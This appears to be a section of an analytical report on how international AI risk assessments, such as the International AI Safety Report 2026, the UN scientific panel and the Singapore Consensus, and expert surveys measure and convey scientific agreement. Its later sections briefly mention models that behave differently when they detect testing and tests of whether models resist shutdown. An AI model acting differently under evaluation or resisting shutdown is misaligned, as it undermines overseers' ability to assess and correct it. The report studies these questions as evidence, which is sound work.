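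### How the 2026 edition words disagreement

The same section reports that experts disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be, citing Field's survey and the much larger AI Impacts survey. Surveys are the right kind of source for a claim about what experts believe, but the section says only that "some" experts find human extinction plausible and "others" don't, and "some" could mean 5% or 60%. The section could have included the surveys' percentages with a warning about low response rates.

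Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible. Bengio co-wrote one, a 2024 article in *Science*, with a group that included the senior adviser Geoffrey Hinton and Sören Mindermann, who was the Chair's scientific adviser. Stuart Russell, another senior adviser, co-wrote a second, and one of the report's informal reviewers wrote a third.

The report cites four works for the opposing view: a discourse analysis of AI hype, an article in a medical ethics journal, a survey of sceptical arguments, and a philosophical analysis of such arguments. Roman Yampolskiy, who considers an existential catastrophe almost certain, co-wrote the survey. Carina Prunkl, one of the report's two lead writers, co-wrote the philosophical analysis.

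Readers who follow these citations will hear directly from some of the most prominent people who worry about extinction, and partly second-hand from those who don't. Second-hand accounts can be fair, but a technical argument by a leading sceptic such as Yann LeCun would have balanced the *Science* article better.

The writers also explain the disagreement, attributing it to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. This follows the rule that the report should explain why experts disagree, and it is helpful because researchers can study each question separately. However, they don't cite a source for the explanation, and they omit Field's suggestion that some sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research.

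Anyone who reads only the executive summary will miss the disagreement, because the paragraph on loss of control doesn't mention it. The paragraph on jobs does mention that economists disagree.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. It had about four months to agree on a text covering subjects from agriculture and child safety to cyberattacks.

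According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", but no member has to endorse every point. This is a stronger claim than the International AI Safety Report makes, because the members affirm that they broadly agree with the findings. Readers still learn little about how many members support any particular finding. Suppose the report has 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejects five of them. Each member then accepts 95% of the report, which most people would call broad agreement. The 200 rejections could be spread evenly, leaving each finding with 38 supporters, or they could all fall on the same ten findings, leaving each of those with only 20.

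According to The National, Ressa said that the panel had deliberately been cautious and had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. This is a good reason to trust the findings in the report, but it also means that readers can't see how much support the excluded findings had. If the threshold were 32 members out of 40, the report would omit a finding with 31 supporters just as it would omit one with two, and readers would never know that the panel had considered either. The panel's mandate covers disagreements too, yet the executive summary doesn't mention any question on which scientists disagree.

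Panels that must reach consensus also tend to choose wording that members can accept whatever probabilities they have in mind. For example, the United Nations report states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents won't violate instructions. The International AI Safety Report is more informative on this point because it at least states that experts disagree about the likelihood.

A summary can be worded more strongly than the text a panel agreed on. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", while the panel's web page gives the report's central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The members affirmed only broad agreement with the report as a whole, which is much weaker than voting for the web page's sentence. It would therefore be a mistake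 to cite that sentence as proof that 40 experts agree that current safeguards are inadequate.

Members' public remarks reveal more about their differences. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, an AFP story published in The Straits Times in September 2026, reports three members' responses to recent warnings about AI. One came from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treated the risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant, and that the debate was turning into ideology. Bengio also wanted a calmer discussion, but one that still covered how severe the risks were. He distinguished what scientists know from what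 they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

These are differences of emphasis, and none of the three contradicted the report. But the panel is supposed to document disagreements about what experts can extrapolate from the evidence, and the executive summary omits this one.

### Agreement on what to study

The Singapore meeting of May 2026 followed one in April 2025 that produced the first Singapore Consensus on research priorities. The 2025 document divided safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 document added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

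Like other agreements on what to do, this one doesn't show that people agree on the facts. For example, one of the 2026 priorities is to develop tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A researcher who thinks the idea of losing control of AI makes no sense can still endorse this priority, because she may want to know whether a product will behave as well for customers as in the laboratory.

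The document suggests another reason agreement came easily. It describes safety research as an area of mutual interest, in which companies and countries can often share results while giving up little or no competitive advantage. That is a good reason to cooperate, but by Miller's standard it also weakens the agreement as evidence about the risk, because shared interests could produce agreement whatever the participants knew.

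The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting held to agree on research priorities, but it also contains factual claims, such as an estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. The estimate may well be right, but it is better judged by its sources than by the number of contributors, which adds little support because they met for a different purpose.

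### Shared members and shared evidence

The two panel reports and the Singapore Consensus all conclude that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to assess its risks, but their agreement doesn't amount to three independent confirmations.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. At least four other members of the UN panel have worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to both editions, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel, and Hoda Heidari helped write the 2025 edition. Five of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee, including Bengio, have worked on at least one edition of the report. Leslie Teo, another UN panel member, contributed to the Singapore document.

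The documents also refer to each other and rely on some of the same evidence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control cites the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes itself as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel's executive summary cites "one study" for its claim that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. This is almost certainly METR's work, which the International AI Safety Report also relies on. Both panels use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the difficulty of acting before the evidence is complete.

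The formula for the effective number of sources gives a rough estimate of how much correlated errors matter. If the errors of the two panel reports have a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the two reports count as 2/1.6, or 1.25, independent reports. Adding the Singapore Consensus with the same correlation raises the number to about 1.4.

The UN panel's report is still useful because most of the panel's members had no part in the International AI Safety Report and could have objected to conclusions that seemed unsupported. When two groups read the same studies and reach the same conclusion, it is less likely that either misread them, but if the studies are flawed, both groups will probably be wrong.

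### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the UN panel released its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not shown how it was independent of companies or governments. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions for the funding. The UN requires panel members to declare their interests, but the critics found no individual declarations in the report.

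They also point out that the panel hasn't explained how it decides what to include when members disagree. This is probably their most important criticism, because the decision rule determines how much influence a conflict of interest can have. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Those four couldn't block a finding on their own if it needed 32 supporters, but any three members could block one that needed 38.

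Tucker and colleagues see a similar problem in the evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The critics give METR's doubling-time estimate as an example. METR is a non-profit, so the criticism is a little harsh, but the panel could have explained how it allowed for ties to developers. Tucker and colleagues also note that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. The panel doesn't explain how it chose its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the choice of members.

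The case for the panel's independence rests mainly on its design. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that the panel was meant to be free from undue influence by governments, companies and the UN itself. The developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this. The panel also states that it had full discretion over the content of its report. That partly answers the critics' question about whether governments filter its findings, as they can when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Ressa told reporters that the UN had created the panel to be independent, and that its commitment was to "the facts, the evidence and to humanity".

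Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The panel may well be independent in practice, but readers currently have to trust its word. This is partly because, by Oweke's account, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and so adopted a vague resolution that didn't settle how the panel would make its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. A vague resolution can also leave other matters open, such as where the UN panel's secretariat sits. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to place it in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but according to the critics it is now there.

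The critics disclose their own connections in the article. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the article.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its decision rule, its members' interests and records of its deliberations, and to present competing views where there is no consensus. They also want the UN to pool donations and separate the secretariat from the panel's scientific work. Publishing the decision rule and the interests would take little effort and would settle much of the dispute. Publishing detailed records is riskier, because members may be less willing to contradict their employers or governments if their remarks will become public. An anonymous count of how many members accept each finding would avoid this problem, and readers would learn much more from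 it than from the phrase "broad consensus". The panel has time to introduce such a count before its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

Between annual reports, the panel can publish short thematic briefs. Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny, so a brief may not have the same support as a finding in an annual report.

### The two-track proposal

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, August 2024) proposed two separate assessments before the UN panel existed. The UN would lead a process that covered AI broadly and involved its member states. An independent group would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. This second assessment might be hosted by the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) or a scientific body such as the International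 Science Council. The two would coordinate carefully but remain independent.

The proposal is meant to balance political legitimacy with scientific rigour and speed. Governments are more likely to accept an assessment they helped shape, but involving all of them takes time and exposes the text to political pressure. A small independent group can work faster and report unwelcome findings more freely, but countries that had no part in the work may ignore it.

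The current arrangement partly resembles this plan. The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN panel, which also covers benefits, human rights and economic development. But governments have a smaller role in the UN panel than Pouget and colleagues seem to have intended. The International AI Safety Report also still depends on one government, since the UK's AISI provides much of its secretariat.

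Bengio also leads both assessments, which makes it easier to avoid duplicated work and contradictory definitions but makes their agreement less informative. Readers would learn more if the panels had different chairs and few members in common, and if each wrote down its main findings before seeing the other's draft. If the panels then gave the same claim about loss of control different ratings, readers could compare their reasons and see which evidence or assumption the ratings depended on.

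## When an account of the evidence can replace a survey

A government that wants to know whether AI researchers accept a claim can ask them, or read an account of the evidence and infer what most of them probably think.

A survey gives the distribution of experts' beliefs, including beliefs they have never published, but rarely the reasons for them. Two researchers may both put a risk at 10%, one because of a sound argument and the other because of one that was refuted years ago, and their answers would be identical. A traceable account gives reasons that readers can check, but it offers only its authors' estimate of what other experts think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, states that experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will improve in specialised domains by 2028–2030, but gives no figures for how many hold each view.

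An account of the evidence is a better guide to what informed experts think than to what all experts think. Suppose 30% of a field has read the evidence for a claim. If 95% of those people accept the claim and 60% of the others do, overall agreement is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 70%. A good account could include a fairly accurate estimate of the 95%, but the 30% and the 60% could not be worked out from the evidence.

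### What surveys of AI researchers have found

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The earlier rounds, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. It received 2,052 responses (10%, compared with about 15% in the 2023 round) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

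Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These shares depend on who replied. The true share giving at least 10% would be about 34% if researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, and about 68% if they were half as likely. In the 2023 round, most of the groups that AI Impacts compared had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people with different opinions also responded at similar rates.

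An older poll shows how uneven response rates can affect a survey's average. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll that invited four groups to estimate how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run. The response rate was 65% among participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, which the researchers had organised or hosted, and 10% among members of a Greek AI association. On average, the conference group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24%, and the Greek group put it at 6%. The published average for all respondents was 18%, but weighting the groups by the number of people invited lowers it to about 12%.

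Self-selection can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a slightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question.

The AI Impacts sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of these companies, gives some idea of their views. It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and asks the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. However, the signatories may want the option of slowing down without wanting to use it yet.

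### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when machines could do so in every occupation. Machines that met the first description would presumably meet the second, so the two groups' forecasts should be close.

| Round | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
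|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know what explains the gap between the two dates. Respondents considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. A newspaper could report either date as the experts' forecast.

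Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because they couldn't tell which was more accurate.

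Four versions of the question about extreme outcomes produced more consistent answers. According to AI Impacts' FAQ on its methods, three had a median of 5% in 2023, and the one about people's inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10%. This is odd because that version describes a narrower event, which can't be more likely. AI could also cause extinction or disempowerment while under human control, for example if a dictator used it. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. AI Impacts is right that the median was at least 5% for every version, but a difference between 5% and 10% on two differently worded questions means little.

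Respondents may also rate a risk as serious only when a survey mentions it. Portfolio cites a study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

Answers about the pace of AI depend just as much on how the question is worded. When the latest AI Impacts round asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. In another survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. People who are content with the current pace could easily oppose the fastest possible one.

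In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In November, Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The articles may describe the same survey, because their figures are consistent if at least another 10% or so wanted development to stop.

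Opinion may well have shifted in the two years between these surveys, but the increase from 34% to more than half doesn't show that it did. The questions and samples differ too much, and with 103 respondents the sampling error alone is nearly 10 percentage points in either direction.

People can drop even careful wording when they repeat a result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view in the AI Impacts survey as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

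### Forecasting panels and Delphi studies

In a forecasting panel, researchers repeatedly ask the same people for specific predictions and score them once the outcomes are known. A Bloomberg article published by Insider.gr describes how the Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) this way and compares its experts with experienced forecasters and the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. According to Portfolio, the median expert nevertheless expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

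LEAP's main advantage over an ordinary survey is that its forecasts can be scored, so readers can learn how far to trust the panel. Scoring doesn't help with forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if they came true. LEAP has also had problems with question wording. One question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of the scenario and later corrected. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but none of them would expect most of the panel to choose it.

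Experts' forecasts have been wrong before, which is a reason not to treat their beliefs as facts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and that experts underestimated it even more. They expected AI to need years to write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT did it within months. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, however, experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. Because experts have erred in both directions, there is no simple way to correct their forecasts.

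A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers, so the result includes some of the reasoning that an ordinary survey leaves out. The largest on AI risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. Experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued as they were. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

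These numbers are high in good part because the definition of a catastrophe was broad. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone caused losses that large in 2005. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The severity scale also seems to have a gap. The paper describes "severe" losses as ending at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones as starting at $100 billion, so it is unclear where an expert should have put a loss of $50 billion. The researchers also warn against combining the 24 probabilities into one, because the risks overlap (MIT press release, GlobeNewswire, 2026).

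The study defined consensus generously, as 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale. An even split between experts who called a group minimally (2), moderately (3) and highly vulnerable (4) to a risk would count as consensus. Even so, the experts agreed mainly on which groups were most vulnerable. Only 14% of the ratings with a median of "moderately vulnerable" met the rule, compared with 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable".

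The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that two of the bank's staff were on the panel, but the panel had 272 members, so those two could hardly have changed the averages.

### The case for asking directly

Vickers and colleagues used a much simpler method to survey scientists on the cause of COVID-19. Contacts at the scientists' own institutions sent them a single statement to rate on a five-point scale. About 34% replied, more than three times the rate in the latest AI Impacts round. The results record responses to an exact statement at a known date, and include thousands of people who had never published on the subject.

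Researchers could use a network like this to ask thousands of computer scientists within weeks whether they agree with a claim such as "a skilled attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards". This would take much less work than reading and classifying all the papers.

A survey that asks people whether they agree with a single statement doesn't record their reasons and can't capture a probability or a condition. Surveys are also poorly suited to claims that only a few hundred people have studied, because most respondents would be repeating what they had heard. A large sample would make the result look more authoritative than it was. For such claims, a good account of the evidence would often be more useful.

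### Conditions for doing without a survey

An account of the evidence can replace a survey if the claim is empirical, the evidence is public, the lines of evidence are independent, dissenters publish, and the account records its authors' individual judgements. Each of these conditions is open to objections.

An account of a value judgement would mostly reflect its authors' values. The AI Impacts results illustrate how loosely beliefs about risk determine views on policy. Extinction or disempowerment was given a chance of 10% or more by 51% of respondents, and 34% preferred slower progress, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 17% gave that chance but didn't prefer slower progress. Requiring only that a claim be empirical lets in forecasts that nobody can check for decades. It would be better to require that someone could test the claim now.

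A report that METR published in November 2026 on AI development at Anthropic shows why the evidence needs to be public. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because the company considered it proprietary. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". An account based on this report couldn't show that outside researchers accept the conclusion, since they haven't seen that evidence.

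Four people with 11 weeks of access probably know more about Anthropic than anyone who relies on public data, and it would be foolish to ignore them. It is reasonable to use private evidence to support the claim itself, but not to infer what people who haven't seen it believe.

Independent lines of evidence protect against a shared flaw, which also makes expert agreement less fragile. A claim with three separate lines of support would survive the loss of one. Experts who have all read the same flawed study may agree perfectly, but a single correction could change everyone's mind after the account appears.

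People writing an account of the evidence can only answer objections they know about, so dissenters need to publish. Nobody can tell from the literature how many dissenters have stayed silent, so checking this condition takes a survey, though it can be a small one. If 10% of a field privately rejects a claim, a survey of 30 randomly chosen experts has a 96% chance of finding at least one who does (1 − 0.9^30), provided that all 30 answer honestly. A few dozen phone calls might be enough, and the caller can also ask for reasons.

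Recording each author's judgement anonymously turns the panel into a small survey and prevents agreed wording from hiding disagreement. But a panel is a poor sample of the field even when its members answer frankly. If 18 of 20 authors accept a finding, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the field that accepts it runs from about 68% to 99%. That interval assumes the authors were chosen at random, and no panel is chosen that way.

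Few claims about AI meet all five conditions, but some are so modest that failing one or two does little harm.

### Three claims

| Condition | Models sometimes behave differently under test | AI gives novices substantial help with biological weapons | Advanced AI will escape human control this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical claim | Yes | Yes, once someone defines "substantial" | Yes, but nobody can test it yet |
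| Public evidence | Mostly | Partly | Only indirect |
| Independent lines | Several | Few | No direct ones |
| Dissenters publish | Hardly matters | Partly | Partly, and often outside journals |
| Individual judgements recorded | Hardly matters | Rarely | Rarely |

An account of the evidence is enough for the first claim, because "sometimes" requires only a few well-documented cases, and AISI and other testers have found them in several models. A researcher who saw no difference in another model would not refute the claim, so it matters little whether such researchers publish. A survey might still find that 15% disagree, but most likely because they hadn't read the test reports or took the statement to mean that models deceive their testers on purpose. That stronger claim would need its own account and also a survey, because researchers disagree about what would count as a purpose.

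The claim about biological weapons needs both an account of the evidence and a survey. An account can distinguish written tasks from laboratory work, which a yes-or-no survey would blur together. But much of the relevant evidence is secret, and specialists with clearance may hold views they can't publish. An anonymous survey could show whether people who have seen the secret evidence are more worried than those who haven't, without revealing the evidence itself.

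Survey respondents should make predictions that someone can check. If they are asked "Does AI help novices substantially?", each may use a different threshold for "substantially". It would be more useful to ask what share of novices would complete a specified set of laboratory tasks with and without a particular model, and then to run the trial. Experts predicted the results of Hong's trial poorly, so the survey shouldn't be used alone.

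An account of the evidence can't establish that experts agree on the third claim. It can set out the argument step by step and cite tests of some of the steps, such as whether current models resist being shut down, but well-informed people disagree about what those results mean for systems that nobody has built. If a panel wrote that experts agree the claim is true, or agree it is false, readers couldn't check that statement against the evidence.

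Surveys are the only good way to find out what experts believe here, and they show a wide spread. The closest AI Impacts question, about loss of control leading to extinction or disempowerment, had a median answer of 10% in 2023, but it had no deadline and left out milder losses of control. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and forecasters with strong records put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

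### When an account and a survey disagree

An account of the evidence may give a claim high confidence while a survey finds that only half of the experts accept it. The experts may not have read the evidence, or they may have interpreted the claim differently. They may also know of unpublished failed replications, in which case the account is wrong.

Surveyors could help separate these explanations by giving the account to a random half of the respondents before asking the question. If 80% of the readers accept the claim, compared with 50% of the others, most of the disagreement was due to unfamiliarity. If acceptance is 50% in both groups, the surveyors should collect the readers' objections and send them to the account's authors, who could answer them or lower the rating. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people in each half, which is feasible for a short survey but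 not for one the size of the Cybernews poll.

The opposite mismatch is harder to interpret. If 80% of experts accept a claim but an account of the evidence shows only limited support for it, the experts may have private evidence or useful practical experience, or they may be following one another. Comparing experts who have access to unreleased models with those who don't would help distinguish these explanations. If only those with access are confident, private evidence could explain this, but so could their employers' interests. If both groups are equally confident, those without access are probably relying on what others say.

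A survey and a report sometimes differ because of their dates, and the survey isn't always more current. The latest AI Impacts survey answers were 21 months old when they were published, while the International AI Safety Report came out about two months after its cutoff for evidence. Both kinds of source can go out of date quickly. Mother Jones describes how the warnings of prominent safety researchers became far more urgent within a few weeks in autumn 2026.

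Surveys can also check claims of agreement that come without an account of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (18 November 2026) opened its case against the "breakneck pursuit" of AI that can build itself with "Experts agree". In the Cybernews poll a month earlier, 30% of researchers found it very plausible that such AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The poll was small, but it suggests that concern is widespread and varies greatly in strength.

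The most useful check would be to have the panel writing an account predict a survey's result before anyone runs the survey. Researchers may be poor judges of what their colleagues think. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 56% of respondents believed that they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. If panels made such predictions for a few dozen claims, readers would learn how far off the predictions usually were, and for which kinds of claim the survey had added nothing.

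## How consensus assessments are used in decisions about AI safety

Governments set up the two international AI panels to inform their decisions. There is good evidence that governments receive the panels' reports and some evidence that they use them, but very little that a report has changed any government's decision. To show that a report had influence, one needs some idea of what the government would have done without it. Good evidence would be a draft law that changed after the report came out, or minutes in which officials gave one of its findings as the reason for their decision. A citation is weaker evidence, because officials can add it after they have decided.

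### AI summits

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, and its writers have timed each edition for a later summit. A week before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, predicted that the interim version would play "a substantial role informing our discussions", according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Her government had commissioned the report and the summit had not yet taken place, so her statement is evidence of what she hoped the report would do.

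The first full edition of the report was ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. Bommasani contrasts what two American vice presidents said at these summits. In 2023, Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Governments had much more evidence about AI risks in 2025 than in 2023, so the American position probably changed more because of the election in between than because of anything in the report.

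### The UN Global Dialogue

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the UN's scientific panel must present its findings at every session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting for governments, companies and other groups. The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, five days after the panel released its preliminary report. Capital FM wrote beforehand that the report would serve as the scientific foundation for the discussions.

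The governments mostly talked about access to AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found very little in the participants' statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. In September, the two diplomats who had chaired the session published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The four areas do not include the panel's warning that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking.

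One phrase in the chairs' summary does seem to show the influence of the United Nations panel. The chairs wrote that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", and the panel had written that the AI divide is "not just about access, but about capacity". However, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups ranked safety first. The chairs may have taken the wording from the panel, but capacity-building was already a priority for governments.

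Tanner and colleagues also summarise, without naming speakers, a meeting of policy specialists held later that month. Some participants credited the panel with extending the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. This is plausible, and influencing an agenda can matter, but it falls well short of influencing a decision. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the session's main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives.

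Governments can also reject international action without disputing any finding. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States would have no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Brazil's President Lula accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its panel (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026), but neither remark addressed whether the panel's findings were correct.

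The second session, in May 2027, may be a better test of whether the panel's findings influence governments. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the session's chairs must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". If a government changes its priorities between the two sessions and cites the panel's findings as the reason, that will be stronger evidence of influence than anything from the first session in Geneva.

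### Laws and national strategies

Laws in California and China are the most likely cases of consensus assessments influencing decisions. According to Tanner and colleagues, the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, draw on the International AI Safety Report and on a report commissioned by the state. Participants at the same meeting said that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and affect which risks officials track.

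If this is right, the report has changed how lawmakers classify risks. That is useful, but lawmakers can adopt the categories without accepting any finding about how large the risks are. Comparing drafts of the laws from before and after each edition of the report could test both claims.

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, an Indian minister describes the report as useful for shaping national strategies. However, the United Nations panel cites an estimate that less than a third of developing countries have such a strategy.

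The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art". This part of the law relies on expert consensus, but Bommasani points out that researchers haven't yet agreed on what the state of the art is.

The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than a consensus finding, which is sensible for a warning system. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but if it did, there would be a documented link between the experts' judgement and the decision, which the summits and the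 Global Dialogue lack.

Climate science has had a stronger route into policy for decades. IPCC reports preceded both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and because governments approve each summary line by line, they find it hard to dispute the contents in later negotiations. Neither AI panel asks governments to approve its text, which protects the panels' independence but also makes their findings easier to ignore.

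### The evidence dilemma

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma", but in slightly different ways. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel says that policymakers need evidence but may get it too late to use it. This omits the risk of acting too early, so someone who read only the UN version could easily conclude that there isn't one.

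In *Science and speculation*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives an example of how quickly evidence can go out of date. In a randomised trial, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. A government that had waited for the second result would have had only the first, which described tools that people no longer used.

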